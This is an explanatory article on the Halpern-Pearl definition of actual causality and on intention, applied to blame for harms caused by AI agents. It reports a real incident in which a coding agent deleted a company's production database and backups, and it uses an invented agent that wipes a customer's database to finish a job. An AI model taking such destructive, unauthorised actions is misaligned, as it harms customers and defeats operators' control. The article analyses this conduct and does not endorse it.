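# Actual causality and intention: deciding whether an AI system caused or intended a harm

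## What is being asked when an AI system is said to have caused or intended a harm?

Actual causality is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about. Intention is the aim with which an agent acts. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over both, mostly about people. In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a mathematical definition of actual cause, and other researchers have since built definitions of harm, blame and intention on the same kind of model and applied them to AI systems. In an introduction to the Causal Incentives Working Group's research, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues explain that harm and intention both depend on causality, because harm concerns how something influenced a person's well-being, and intention concerns the reasons for an action, which are causes of it.

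### Four questions about one event

On April 24, 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and according to Live Science, in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it wiped the data and the backups with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. At least four questions arise about this event:

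- Did the agent cause the loss?
- Did it foresee the loss?
- Did it intend the loss?
- Is the agent to blame, or is someone else?

Causation looks easy to establish, since the agent's call wiped the storage volume. For intention, there is the agent's own account, which PocketOS's founder Jer Crane published and Jacobs (2026) quoted in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. According to that account, the agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch and guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment (a test copy of the system). If so, it neither foresaw nor intended the loss. But the account is weak evidence of what produced the call, because a language model wrote it afterwards, on request. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the agent, since Railway's interface let one call erase a volume without confirmation and the backups were on the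 same volume as the live data. Railway later restored the data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The recovery affects how bad the harm was, but not what the agent foresaw or intended.

An agent can also know that its action will cause a harm without intending that harm. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a man, Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob causes and foresees the loss of the car, but on the paper's account he does not intend it, because destroying the car was not one of his reasons for lighting the fire. Many people would still blame him for it.

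Outside a formal framework, people tend to mix questions about causation with questions about intention. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants in Britain and the United States short fictional stories in which a user instructs an AI system and the system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and foreseeability, and also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution. In the first study, the user had only asked the system to make money. The 50 participants rated the system at 80.4 for causality and the user at 42.2, with a similar gap for blame. In the second study, one group read that the user had ordered the hacking itself, and rated the user at 82 for causality and the system at 62.2. Yet this group's ratings of how likely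 the losses would have been without each party showed no significant difference between the two. The system hacked the accounts in both stories, but it chose the illegal means in the first and the user chose them in the second, so ideas about intention and autonomy seem to have influenced participants' judgements of causation.

A later study in the same series added a developer who had learned in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway. Participants gave the developer the highest rating for foreseeability and the malicious user the most blame. These are opinions about invented stories that all involve the same crime, but they matter because, as Carro and Lagnado point out, legal decisions about causation often rest on the same common sense.

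Some law already separates these questions. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, added by AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The section does not mention intention.

### General claims and claims about one occasion

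The sentence "this model causes outages" is a general claim. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes such claims, which philosophers call claims of type or general causality, from claims of actual (or token) causality. For example, "smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim of type causality, while the claim that David got cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for three decades is a claim of actual causality.

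Evidence for a general causal claim does not settle a claim about a single occasion, or vice versa. Suppose companies that deploy a certain agent have twice as many outages as similar companies that don't. That supports the claim that the agent causes outages in general, and an engineer deciding whether to deploy it needs little more. But it leaves open whether the agent caused last Tuesday's outage, which may have come from a failed power supply. Similarly, an agent that has run safely ten thousand times can still have caused the one loss that a customer is suing over. Because questions of liability and blame usually concern a single occasion, frequencies are not enough to answer them. An investigator has to establish how the outcome came about and what would have happened otherwise.

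### A model of one night

In an invented example, an AI agent must finish a job by 02:05, but the disk is full. At 02:00 the agent deletes a customer's database. This frees enough space for the job to finish on time, but the customer's records are gone. The agent does not know that a faulty script would have deleted the same database at 02:10 anyway.

A structural causal model describes such a story with variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, while each endogenous variable has an equation that fixes its value from the values of other variables. The database story can be modeled with five endogenous variables, each taking the value 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and one exogenous variable, E, which stands for whatever led the agent to delete or not.

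| Variable | Meaning of the value 1 | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent deletes the database at 02:00 | A = E |
| F | The disk has enough free space for the job | F = A |
| J | The job finishes by 02:05 | J = F |
| S | The faulty script deletes the database at 02:10 | S = 1 − A |
| L | The customer's records are gone by morning | L = max(A, S) |

The last equation makes L equal to 1 if either the agent or the script deletes the database. A context is an assignment of values to the exogenous variables, here just E. In the story, E = 1, so the equations give A = 1, F = 1, J = 1, S = 0 and L = 1. No variable depends on itself, directly or indirectly, so each context has exactly one solution. The full disk and the fault in the script are built into the equations, but a modeller who wanted to vary them would add an exogenous variable for each.

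Unlike equations in algebra, these have a direction. F = A means that the deletion determines the free space, and the reverse does not hold. The direction matters under an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and overrides its equation. If an engineer plugs in a second disk at 02:00, F = 1 replaces F = A in the model, written F ← 1. The job now finishes whatever the agent does, and A keeps the value that E gave it. An investigator who only reads in the log that space became free, and knows of no second disk, can infer that the agent deleted something, but the engineer who added the disk can't infer anything about the agent from the free space.

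Interventions give a precise meaning to "what would have happened otherwise". To model the night without the deletion, we keep the context, set A ← 0 and solve the equations again. The result is F = 0, J = 0, S = 1 and L = max(0, 1) = 1. The job fails, the script reaches the database at 02:10, and the records are lost anyway.

### The but-for test and where it fails

The oldest way to turn such a calculation into a verdict is the but-for test, which courts use: an event caused an outcome if, but for the event, the outcome would not have occurred. Halpern's 2015 paper states it for causal models. X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome in a given context if two conditions hold:

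1. X = x and the outcome both actually occur.
2. There is some other value x′ such that, after the intervention X ← x′, the outcome does not occur.

The but-for test correctly identifies the deletion as a cause of the job's finishing on time, because A = 1 and J = 1 both occur and setting A ← 0 gives J = 0. The test fails for the lost records, because setting A ← 0 leaves L = 1. The script is not a but-for cause of the loss either, since it deleted nothing that night (S = 0) and setting S ← 1 would not have saved the records. By the but-for test, nothing in the model caused the loss, even though the agent plainly deleted the records at 02:00.

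Philosophers call this pattern pre-emption, in which one process causes an outcome and so prevents another process from causing it. In the standard example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle that Billy would have shattered if she had not. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a version in which Billy throws exactly when Suzy does not. Its equations are the same as in the database story, with Suzy in place of the agent and Billy in place of the script.

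The result is also odd because the verdict on what the agent did at 02:00 depends on whether the script was sound, even though the script never touched the data. Had it been sound, S would have stayed at 0 whatever the agent did, and the same deletion would have passed the test.

The deletion would pass the test if L meant "the records are gone at 02:05", since the script had not yet run at that moment. The result depends heavily on which variables the modeller picks, so a defender of the test might blame the choice of L. But the customer's complaint is about having no records, and ten more minutes with them would have been worth little. This defence also works only if there is a gap in time between the two deletions. If the script were instead set to delete the database at 02:00 sharp whenever the agent held off, the story would not change much, but the agent's choice would make no difference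 to the records at any moment.

This matters in court because liability normally requires a but-for cause. If the customer sued in California, section 1714.46 would prevent the company running the agent from pleading that the agent had acted autonomously. But nothing in the section's wording would stop the company from arguing that the records would have been lost anyway because of the script. The Halpern-Pearl definition keeps the comparison with what would otherwise have happened, but allows some facts of the actual night to stay fixed in that comparison.

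### Adding the agent's choice and what it gains

The equation A = E treats the deletion as something that just happens. That is enough for asking about causes, but discussing intention also requires an account of why the agent chose as it did, which an influence diagram can represent. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems that train on an objective. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, chance nodes represent what happens in the world, and utility nodes represent what the agent gains or loses. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before it decides.

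In the database example A becomes a decision node, and F, J, S and L are chance nodes. One utility node pays 10 if the job finishes, and another charges 1 for the effort of deleting, so the total is

U = 10J − A.

The arrows form a chain from A through F and J to the first utility node. Arrows also run directly from A to the cost of effort, S and L, and from S to L. No arrow leaves L. In this story, the loss of the records neither benefits nor harms the agent.

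A policy supplies the equation for a decision node by giving a decision for each thing the agent might observe. Once the agent has a policy, the diagram is an ordinary structural causal model, and every calculation in the earlier sections applies. The agent's task is to choose the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of U over all contexts, each weighted by its probability. In the story, the disk is certainly full and the agent has nothing to observe, so there are only two deterministic policies. Deleting gives 10 − 1 = 9 and leaving the database alone gives 0, so the optimal policy is to delete.

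A small variation shows why the theory speaks of policies and not just of actions. Suppose the disk is full on only one night in five, the job finishes without any deletion on the other nights, and the agent can check the disk first. Now there are four deterministic policies:

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Delete only if the disk is full | 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.8 |
| Always delete | 9 |
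| Never delete | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Delete only if the disk is not full | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 |

The best policy deletes on some nights and not others, depending on what the agent sees.

The numbers 10 and −1 are stipulations. Nobody can look up the utilities of a real coding agent, so anyone who draws a diagram for one has to argue for the numbers from its training or behaviour.

### The world as it is and as the agent takes it to be

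An influence diagram can describe the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues show why the choice matters with a well-known example from the philosophy of action. Louis sets out to kill his uncle, but on the way he is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The pedestrian's death and the uncle's death are one event in a diagram of the world, but in a diagram of Louis's beliefs they are separate events, and nothing connects the accident with the uncle. Ward and colleagues conclude that Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, even though he wanted his uncle dead.

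The agent in the database story does not know about the script, so its diagram has no node S and its equation for the loss is L = A. Both diagrams assign a utility of 9 to deleting and 0 to holding off, so deleting is the optimal policy in both. In the agent's diagram, the customer loses the records only if the agent deletes, but in reality the customer loses them either way.

Whether the deletion caused the loss depends on the causal diagram of the world. Whether the agent foresaw the loss depends on the agent's own diagram, where the loss follows with certainty from the deletion, so the agent did foresee it. The agent also wrongly believed that its act was a but-for cause of the loss. Intention depends on both the agent's diagram and its utilities, because a test of intention is whether the agent would still have had reason to act if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. If the PocketOS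 agent's account of itself is accurate, it had a different diagram, with no arrow from the deletion to the production records.

Blame also depends on what the agent believed, and an agent may be unsure which diagram is right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent this with an epistemic state, which consists of a utility function and the probability the agent assigned, before acting, to each combination of model and context it considered possible. An agent that gave the faulty script a probability of 0.3 would expect the records to be lost with probability 1 if it deleted the database and 0.3 if it did not.

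## How does the Halpern-Pearl definition decide what caused an outcome?

The but-for test identifies no cause for the lost records. The Halpern-Pearl definition can identify one because it lets an investigator hold other variables at chosen values while asking what would have happened without the supposed cause. The hard part is deciding which variables and values to allow. Halpern and Pearl gave their first answer in *Causes and Explanations*, a 2001 conference paper, and a stricter one in the 2005 journal version. Halpern tightened the definition again in 2015.

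### The three conditions

Let X = x be the possible cause, where X can be one variable or several, and let φ be the outcome. The expression [Y ← y] φ means that φ holds after the intervention Y ← y, in the same context as before, and ¬φ means that φ does not hold. In a given model and context, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually occur.
- AC2: φ depends counterfactually on X = x, in a sense that differs between the three versions.
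- AC3: X = x is minimal, which means that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 is the same as the first condition of the but-for test. AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

All the difficulty is in AC2. For the 2001 version, the investigator divides the endogenous variables into two groups. Z contains X and the variables through which X brings about the outcome, and W contains the rest. AC2 holds if there is some division of this kind, some other value x′ for X and some values w for W that satisfy both of these:

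- AC2(a): [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. With X changed and W set to w, the outcome does not occur.
- AC2(b): [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values. With X as it was and W set to w, the outcome still occurs, even if we put any of the variables in Z back to their actual values.

AC2(a) is the but-for test under an assumed change of circumstances, which Halpern and Pearl call a contingency. The values w need not be the actual ones, so AC2(a) on its own is very permissive. AC2(b) requires that the contingency has not interfered with the process that led to the outcome. If W is empty, AC2(a) is the ordinary but-for test. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the definition.

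### Whose rock hit the bottle

In the usual form of the rock-throwing story, Suzy and Billy both throw, and both have perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. The obvious model has three variables, ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with the equation

BS = max(ST, BT).

Under the 2001 version, Suzy's throw is a cause in this model. If we set W = {BT} and suppose that Billy had not thrown, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws and stays whole if she doesn't. But the same argument applied to Billy makes his throw a cause too, which is wrong, since his rock never touched the bottle. The error comes from the model rather than the definition, because the equation would be the same if both rocks had hit the bottle together, and then it would be reasonable to call both throws causes.

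Halpern and Pearl therefore add two variables, SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle):

- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise BH = 0
- BS = max(SH, BH)

When both children throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. Suzy's throw is still a cause, again under the contingency that Billy does not throw. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle shattered would depend on Billy's throw, so AC2(a) holds for his throw. But AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws, Suzy does not, and BH is held at its actual value of 0. The bottle stays whole when SH and BH are both 0, so AC2(b) fails. Other choices of W fail as well, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

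Halpern and Pearl conclude from this that, in general, arguing that one event rather than another was the cause requires a variable whose value depends on which event was the cause. They compare it with evidence in court. If two people fired at a victim from different sides, the side on which the bullet entered shows whose shot was fatal.

One might object that the added variables write the desired answer into the model. Halpern and Pearl admit that giving BS a separate value for "shattered as a result of Suzy's rock" would border on cheating, because someone has to know the cause already to assign that value. SH and BH are less suspect, since a camera could record them. The 2005 paper also gives a model with no variables for whose rock hits. At each moment, the bottle is hit if someone throws and it is not yet broken, and it is broken if it was broken a moment earlier or is hit now. Given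 these rules and the times of the throws, the definition again counts Suzy's throw as a cause, but not Billy's.

### Why the definition changed twice

In 2003 Hopkins and Pearl published a case that the 2001 version gets wrong. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, use it to explain the revision. A prisoner dies (D = 1) if P loads a gun for Q and Q fires it, or if R loads and fires his own gun:

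D = max(min(P, Q), R).

In the actual case, P loads Q's gun, Q does not fire, and R shoots the prisoner. P's loading contributes nothing to the death. But the 2001 version allows us to choose W = {Q, R} and suppose that Q fires and R does not. The prisoner then dies if P loads the gun and survives if P does not, so AC2(a) and AC2(b) both hold, and P's loading counts as a cause.

The 2005 version keeps AC2(a) and strengthens the other half:

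- AC2(b), 2005: [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

The outcome must now occur even if we make only some of the changes to W. In the prisoner's case, if we change only R, Q goes back to not firing, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so P's loading is no longer a cause. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues add that the stricter condition gives more intuitive results in program verification, where engineers look for the part of the code that made a program violate its specification.

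The 2005 version still allows contingencies that never happened, and some of these lead to strange verdicts. In an example from Livengood that Halpern discusses, one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2. The 17 votes for the winner are causes of the victory, and the two votes for the loser are not. But under the 2001 and 2005 versions, adding a third candidate for whom nobody votes makes each vote for the loser a cause of the victory. This is because the definitions allow a contingency in which eight of the winner's supporters switch to the third candidate, leaving the winner ahead of that candidate by 9 votes to 8. The winner would then still win if the loser's two supporters voted as they did, but would tie if one of them switched to the third candidate.

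Halpern's 2015 version rules out such contingencies by allowing W to take only its actual values:

- AC2, 2015: there are a set W of variables, whose actual values are w\*, and a value x′ such that [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ.

AC2 holds if the investigator can keep some facts as they actually were, change the supposed cause, and find that the outcome does not occur. AC2(b) is no longer needed, because when X and W both have their actual values, nothing in the model has changed and the outcome occurs, as AC1 already requires. Halpern calls the set W, its values and the alternative x′ a witness, because together they prove that AC2 holds.

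The loser's supporters no longer count as causes, because we may not change the other votes. P's loading is not a cause either, because R actually fired and the prisoner dies whatever P does.

The calculation for Suzy and Billy becomes shorter. If we hold BH at its actual value of 0 (Billy's rock misses) and set ST ← 0, then SH = 0 and BS = max(0, 0) = 0, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because setting BT ← 0 would save the bottle only if Suzy's rock also missed, and we can't hold SH at 0 when her rock actually hit. Halpern revised the definition because people argue in the same way. When they say that Suzy broke the bottle, they point out that her rock actually hit and his did not.

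Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, still use the 2015 version and call it the simplest of the three to state. On their reading, an event is a cause if it is a but-for cause conditional on some fact that actually held. For example, Suzy's throw is a but-for cause of the shattering, conditional on the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle.

Halpern and Pass concede that freezing variables can look ad hoc, but they defend it with the example of a loan. An applicant's gender affects the lender's decision through the applicant's salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. Someone who thinks only salary is a legitimate consideration can freeze the perceived reliability at its actual value to isolate the effect of gender through salary.

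### The verdict on the deleted database

The database model already has the kind of variable that the simple model of the rocks lacked. S records whether the script deleted the database, and on that night S = 0. AC1 holds because A = 1 and L = 1. For AC2, freeze S at 0 and set A ← 0:

L = max(A, S) = max(0, 0) = 0.

AC3 holds because A is a single variable. The deletion is therefore an actual cause of the loss, although not a but-for cause. Given that the script deleted nothing, the customer would have kept the records if the agent had not deleted them. The script is not a cause, because setting S ← 1 leaves L at 1. The freed disk space and the finished job are not causes either, because L does not depend on them.

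The arrows in the model show why the but-for test missed this. The deletion removes the records directly, but it also keeps the script from removing them. These two effects cancel out in the but-for comparison, whereas freezing S leaves only the direct effect.

The verdict also no longer depends on whether the script was sound, because with a sound script the deletion would have been a but-for cause and so an actual cause. Nor does it matter that the agent acted ten minutes before the script would have. Halpern and Pearl make a similar point with Joe, who cannot drink his favourite cocktail from the broken bottle on Tuesday night. Suzy's throw is a cause of his being unable to drink it, even though he would have been in the same position at the same time if Billy alone had thrown. Likewise, the deletion is a cause of the loss even if the script would have run at 02:00 sharp.

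The choice of variables still matters, however. If a modeller leaves out S and writes the script into the equation for the loss, the result is

L = max(A, 1 − A),

which is 1 whatever the agent does. No freezing can then make the deletion a cause. A company that wanted to avoid blame would have a reason to prefer this smaller model. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008), Halpern remarks that disagreements about causes often come down to disagreements about the model. He and Pearl count it as an advantage that their definition moves the dispute there. In this case, the dispute should be easy to settle if anyone has kept the logs. They would show that the script deleted nothing that night, and a model without S can't represent that fact.

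The comparison describes an odd night, on which the agent holds off and the faulty script does nothing, and someone might object to it for that reason. Halpern has since proposed ranking situations by how normal they are, which excludes some comparisons of this kind. But the verdict agrees with a common reaction to such cases. Halpern and Pearl describe two fires moving towards a house, one of which burns it down before the other arrives. They expect that many juries would call the first fire the actual cause, even though the second would certainly have destroyed the house. But they offer no survey of juries, and a court may still insist on a but-for cause.

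### When either of two events was enough

The but-for test also fails in cases of overdetermination, where two events are each enough to produce an outcome and neither prevents the other from having its effect. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest (MD = 1), lightning strikes (LS = 1), and the forest burns down (FF = 1).

Suppose first that the forest burns only if there is both a dropped match and a lightning strike, so that FF = min(MD, LS). Setting either MD or LS to 0 prevents the fire. The match and the lightning are therefore both but-for causes, which makes them causes under every version of the definition.

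Now suppose that either is enough, so that FF = max(MD, LS). Without the match the lightning would have burned the forest, and without the lightning the match would have, so neither is a but-for cause. The 2001 and 2005 versions still count each as a cause. For the lightning, they allow the setting MD ← 0, under which the fire depends on the lightning alone. The 2015 version does not allow this setting, because the arsonist did drop the match. With MD held at its actual value of 1, the forest burns whether or not lightning strikes.

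But X may consist of several variables. Setting both MD and LS to 0 prevents the fire, while changing only one does not, so the pair satisfies AC2 and AC3. Under the 2015 version, the combination of MD = 1 and LS = 1 is the cause of the fire, and each event is part of a cause.

| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Each is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| 2001 and 2005 versions | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
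| 2015 version | Each is a cause | Only the pair is a cause, and each is part of it |

This kind of case had earlier led Halpern and Pearl to reject a rule that only freezes variables. Their 2005 paper argued that causation sometimes shows up only when a variable takes a value it did not actually have, as in a forest with two arsonists where either one's match would have been enough to burn it down. By 2015, Halpern thought that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his new version. He grants that calling the match and the lightning causes outright has some merit, but the 2015 version distinguishes the two kinds of fire, which the earlier versions treat alike. The disagreement is mostly about words, as long as people who use the 2015 version also check whether something is part of a cause.

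Suppose two AI agents, run by different companies, publish the same customer's medical file at the same moment, and either publication alone would have exposed it. Under the 2015 version of the definition, neither agent's action is a cause of the exposure by itself, but each is part of a cause. An investigator who asked about each agent separately, and only about full causes, would clear both companies. To avoid this, the investigator should ask whether each agent's action was a cause or part of one.

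The answer changes if one agent was slightly faster and the website rejected the second upload as a duplicate. The case then has the same structure as the rock-throwing story: the first upload is a cause, and the second is not even part of one. So an investigator has to find out what each system actually contributed, as well as what it could have done alone.

Adding detail to the model can also turn part of a cause into a cause. Halpern adds three variables to the forest fire example, for a fire due to lightning alone, to the match alone, and to both together. In the actual context, only the last has the value 1. If we hold the other two at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is now a full cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. If the modeller adds only the variable for a fire due to the match alone, the lightning is a cause and the match is not even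 part of one. Halpern regards this as a merit, since adding a variable for how the fire started signals that the modeller cares how it started. But two experts could reach different verdicts on the same pair of AI agents because one of them modelled the mechanism in more detail.

Often the contributions are unequal. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, after which the fish die. The verdict depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill them:

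- At 120 kilograms, both companies are but-for causes.
- At 50 kilograms, either company's pollution is enough, so under the 2015 version only the two together are a cause.
- At 80 kilograms, the 2015 version makes only the larger polluter a cause, because the fish die whatever the smaller one does.

In the 80-kilogram case, whether the smaller polluter is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions depends on how much the larger one could have dumped. If the larger polluter could have dumped 50 kilograms, the smaller one is a cause, since the fish would then have died only if the smaller one dumped too. If the larger polluter could dump only 100 kilograms or nothing, the smaller one is not a cause. Halpern notes that in law one would typically want to call the smaller polluter a contributing cause, and he doubts that this should depend on how much the other could have dumped. He suggests leaving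 such cases to degrees of responsibility and blame. The same arithmetic would apply to two AI agents that overload a server with requests.

In the forest fire, both parts of the cause under the 2015 version were causes under the earlier versions. Halpern proves that this always holds. If X = x is part of a cause under the 2015 version, then it is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions. His proof uses the other parts of the cause as a contingency. For the lightning, the other part is the match, so set MD ← 0. The fire now depends on the lightning, as AC2(a) requires. AC2(b) requires the forest to burn when the lightning strikes without the match. It does burn, because otherwise the match would have been a cause by itself, with the lightning frozen at 1, and the pair would not have been minimal. The converse is false, as P's loading of the gun and the votes for the losing candidate show.

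### How hard it is to check for a cause

Solving the equations after one intervention takes little time, but finding the right variables to freeze can take very long. The database model has three variables besides A and L, so there are only eight sets to try. With 30 such variables, there are more than a billion.

Halpern shows that, under the 2015 version, deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Here the proof is a witness, which a computer can check by solving the equations once. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows a method that solves every instance of such a problem quickly.

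To prove that the problem is this hard, Halpern turns a standard logic puzzle into a question about causes. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true (1) or false (0) to the variables X₁ to Xₙ makes a given formula true. He builds a model in which each of these variables copies X₀, and an outcome Y is 1 only if X₀ = 1 and the formula is true. In the actual context, all the variables are 0. If X₀ is set to 1, the variables that the investigator freezes stay at 0 and the others become 1, so each choice of what to freeze tests one assignment. X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0 exactly if at least one assignment makes the formula true. A fast general method for finding causes would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

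When the possible cause consists of several events, the investigator must also check AC3 by showing that no smaller part of it has a witness. This puts the problem in a somewhat harder class, D₁ᵖ, which combines an NP question with a co-NP question, meaning one where a "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly.

The earlier versions are generally harder to check because of AC2(b). After finding a suitable W, the investigator must still check that the outcome survives for every subset of the variables concerned. Problems of this form ("there is a choice such that, for every challenge, ...") belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. According to Aleksandrowicz and colleagues, Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed in 2002 that checking causes under the 2001 version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general, but only NP-complete if every variable has just two values,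 because part of AC2(b) is then redundant.

The 2005 revision lost this advantage. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues prove that its stricter AC2(b) keeps the problem in the harder class even when every variable has only two values. The revision also made AC3 harder to check. AC3 holds automatically under the 2001 version because a cause is always a single event. Halpern showed in 2008 that a cause is not always a single event under the 2005 version, although he and Pearl had believed it was.

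| Version | Is this single event a cause? | Is this combination of events a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NP-complete with two-valued variables, Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general | Causes are always single events |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even with two-valued variables | D₂ᵖ-complete |
| 2015 | NP-complete | D₁ᵖ-complete |

D₂ᵖ is related to Σ₂ᵖ as D₁ᵖ is to NP. These results all concern the worst case. A computer can check every possible witness in a model as small as the database example, and a larger model may have a structure that makes a witness easy to find. But the record of a real agent can contain thousands of variables, and an investigator then needs a search algorithm that avoids trying every set of variables.

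## Where does the definition give doubtful answers?

Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the equations and the context alone determine whether something is a cause. Two stories with matching equations and values therefore get the same verdict, even when most people would judge one story differently from the other.

### An antidote without a poison

Halpern discusses an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. An assassin plans to put lethal poison in a victim's coffee but changes his mind at the last minute and doesn't. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee, and the victim drinks it and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival.

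Let N = 1 mean that there is no poison in the coffee, B = 1 that the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V = 1 that the victim survives. Either condition is enough for survival, so

V = max(N, B).

This equation is the same as the one for the forest fire in which either a match or lightning is enough, and all the variables are 1 in both stories. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the antidote is a cause of the survival because survival depends on it if we suppose that the assassin had used the poison. Under the 2015 version, the antidote is part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. Halpern concludes that any definition that depends only on the equations must treat the antidote like the lightning.

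Suppose a safety filter stops an AI agent from running destructive commands, and one night the agent sends none. The same equation fits this case.

| Story | One sufficient condition | The other | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fire | Lightning strikes | The arsonist drops a match | The forest burns |
| Coffee | There is no poison (N) | The bodyguard adds an antidote (B) | The victim survives (V) |
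| Filter | The agent sends no destructive command (C) | The filter is running (G) | The records are intact (R) |

Under the 2015 version of the definition, the filter is part of a cause of the records' survival on every night when nothing threatens them. Its vendor could therefore take credit for preventing thousands of incidents that were never going to happen.

Another of Hitchcock's examples is harder for the definition. Two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. One puts an antidote in the drink, and the other adds poison only once the antidote is in. Most people deny that the antidote caused the drinker's survival, because without it there would have been no poison. In a version with a filter, a test script sends a destructive command only after checking that the filter is running, so C = 1 − G and R = max(C, G).

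These equations have the same form as those for the deleted database, S = 1 − A and L = max(A, S), with the filter in place of the deletion. Freezing S at 0 made the deletion a cause of the loss, so freezing C at 0 makes the filter a cause of the records' survival. Anyone who accepts the first verdict but rejects the second needs a reason that isn't in the equations.

### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

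Halpern bases his repair on an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. When people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change what was exceptional rather than what was routine. If someone leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home late because of unusually bad traffic, people blame the traffic, not the decision to leave at 5:30 instead of 5:20.

A world is an assignment of values to all the variables. In 2008 Halpern gave each world a rank: 0 if it is reasonably likely, 1 if it is somewhat likely, 2 if it is quite unlikely, and so on. AC2(a) is the condition that the outcome fails to occur once we change the supposed cause. Halpern added the requirement that the world in which this happens must not have a higher rank than the actual one. He allows ties because otherwise an election won by 6 votes to 5 would have no causes if all voting patterns had the same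 rank.

For the coffee, he suggests rank 0 if there is neither poison nor antidote, 1 if there is one of them, and 2 if there are both. He concludes that the antidote is not a cause, but these ranks don't give that result, because the actual world, with only the antidote, and the imagined world, with only the poison, both have rank 1, and the rule allows ties. The repair works only if poison in coffee is less normal than antidote in coffee.

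In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) replace the numbers with an ordering that can leave two worlds incomparable. One world is more normal than another if some of its variables have more typical values and none have less typical ones. In the coffee story, the antidote is atypical in the actual world and the poison is atypical in the imagined one, so the two worlds are incomparable. The antidote is therefore not a cause, because a cause requires an imagined world at least as normal as the actual one. In the forest fire, the imagined world has neither match nor lightning, which makes it more normal than the actual world, so both remain causes.

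The ordering can also distinguish the staged test of the filter from the deleted database. To credit the filter, we have to imagine the test script sending its command with the filter off, which the script never does. To call the agent's deletion a cause, we imagine a night on which neither the agent nor the faulty script deletes anything. If both deletions are abnormal, that night is more normal than the actual one, and the agent's deletion remains a cause.

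But the company running the agent could reply that this script normally runs unless something stops it. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that variables typically follow their equations unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, and the imagined night breaks the equation S = 1 − A. On this view, the actual and imagined nights are abnormal in different ways, so their normality can't be compared and the deletion is not a cause. The verdict depends on whether "normal" means how scripts are supposed to work or how this one actually works.

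Taking normality into account also reduces the number of omissions that count as causes. Halpern describes a hospital with 100 doctors, only one of whom was assigned to treat Billy and forgot to do so. If the model has a variable for each doctor, all 100 doctors' failures to treat Billy are causes of his still being sick. Halpern ranks treatment by the assigned doctor as more normal than treatment by anyone else, which leaves only the assigned doctor's omission as a cause. By the same reasoning, if a hundred engineers could have switched off an agent, only the on-call engineer's failure to do so would count as a cause.

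A reputation for carelessness complicates this. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a neighbour who was asked to water some flowers but is known to be unreliable. They suspect people would see the neighbour's failure as less of a cause of the flowers' death, but would consider the neighbour no less culpable.

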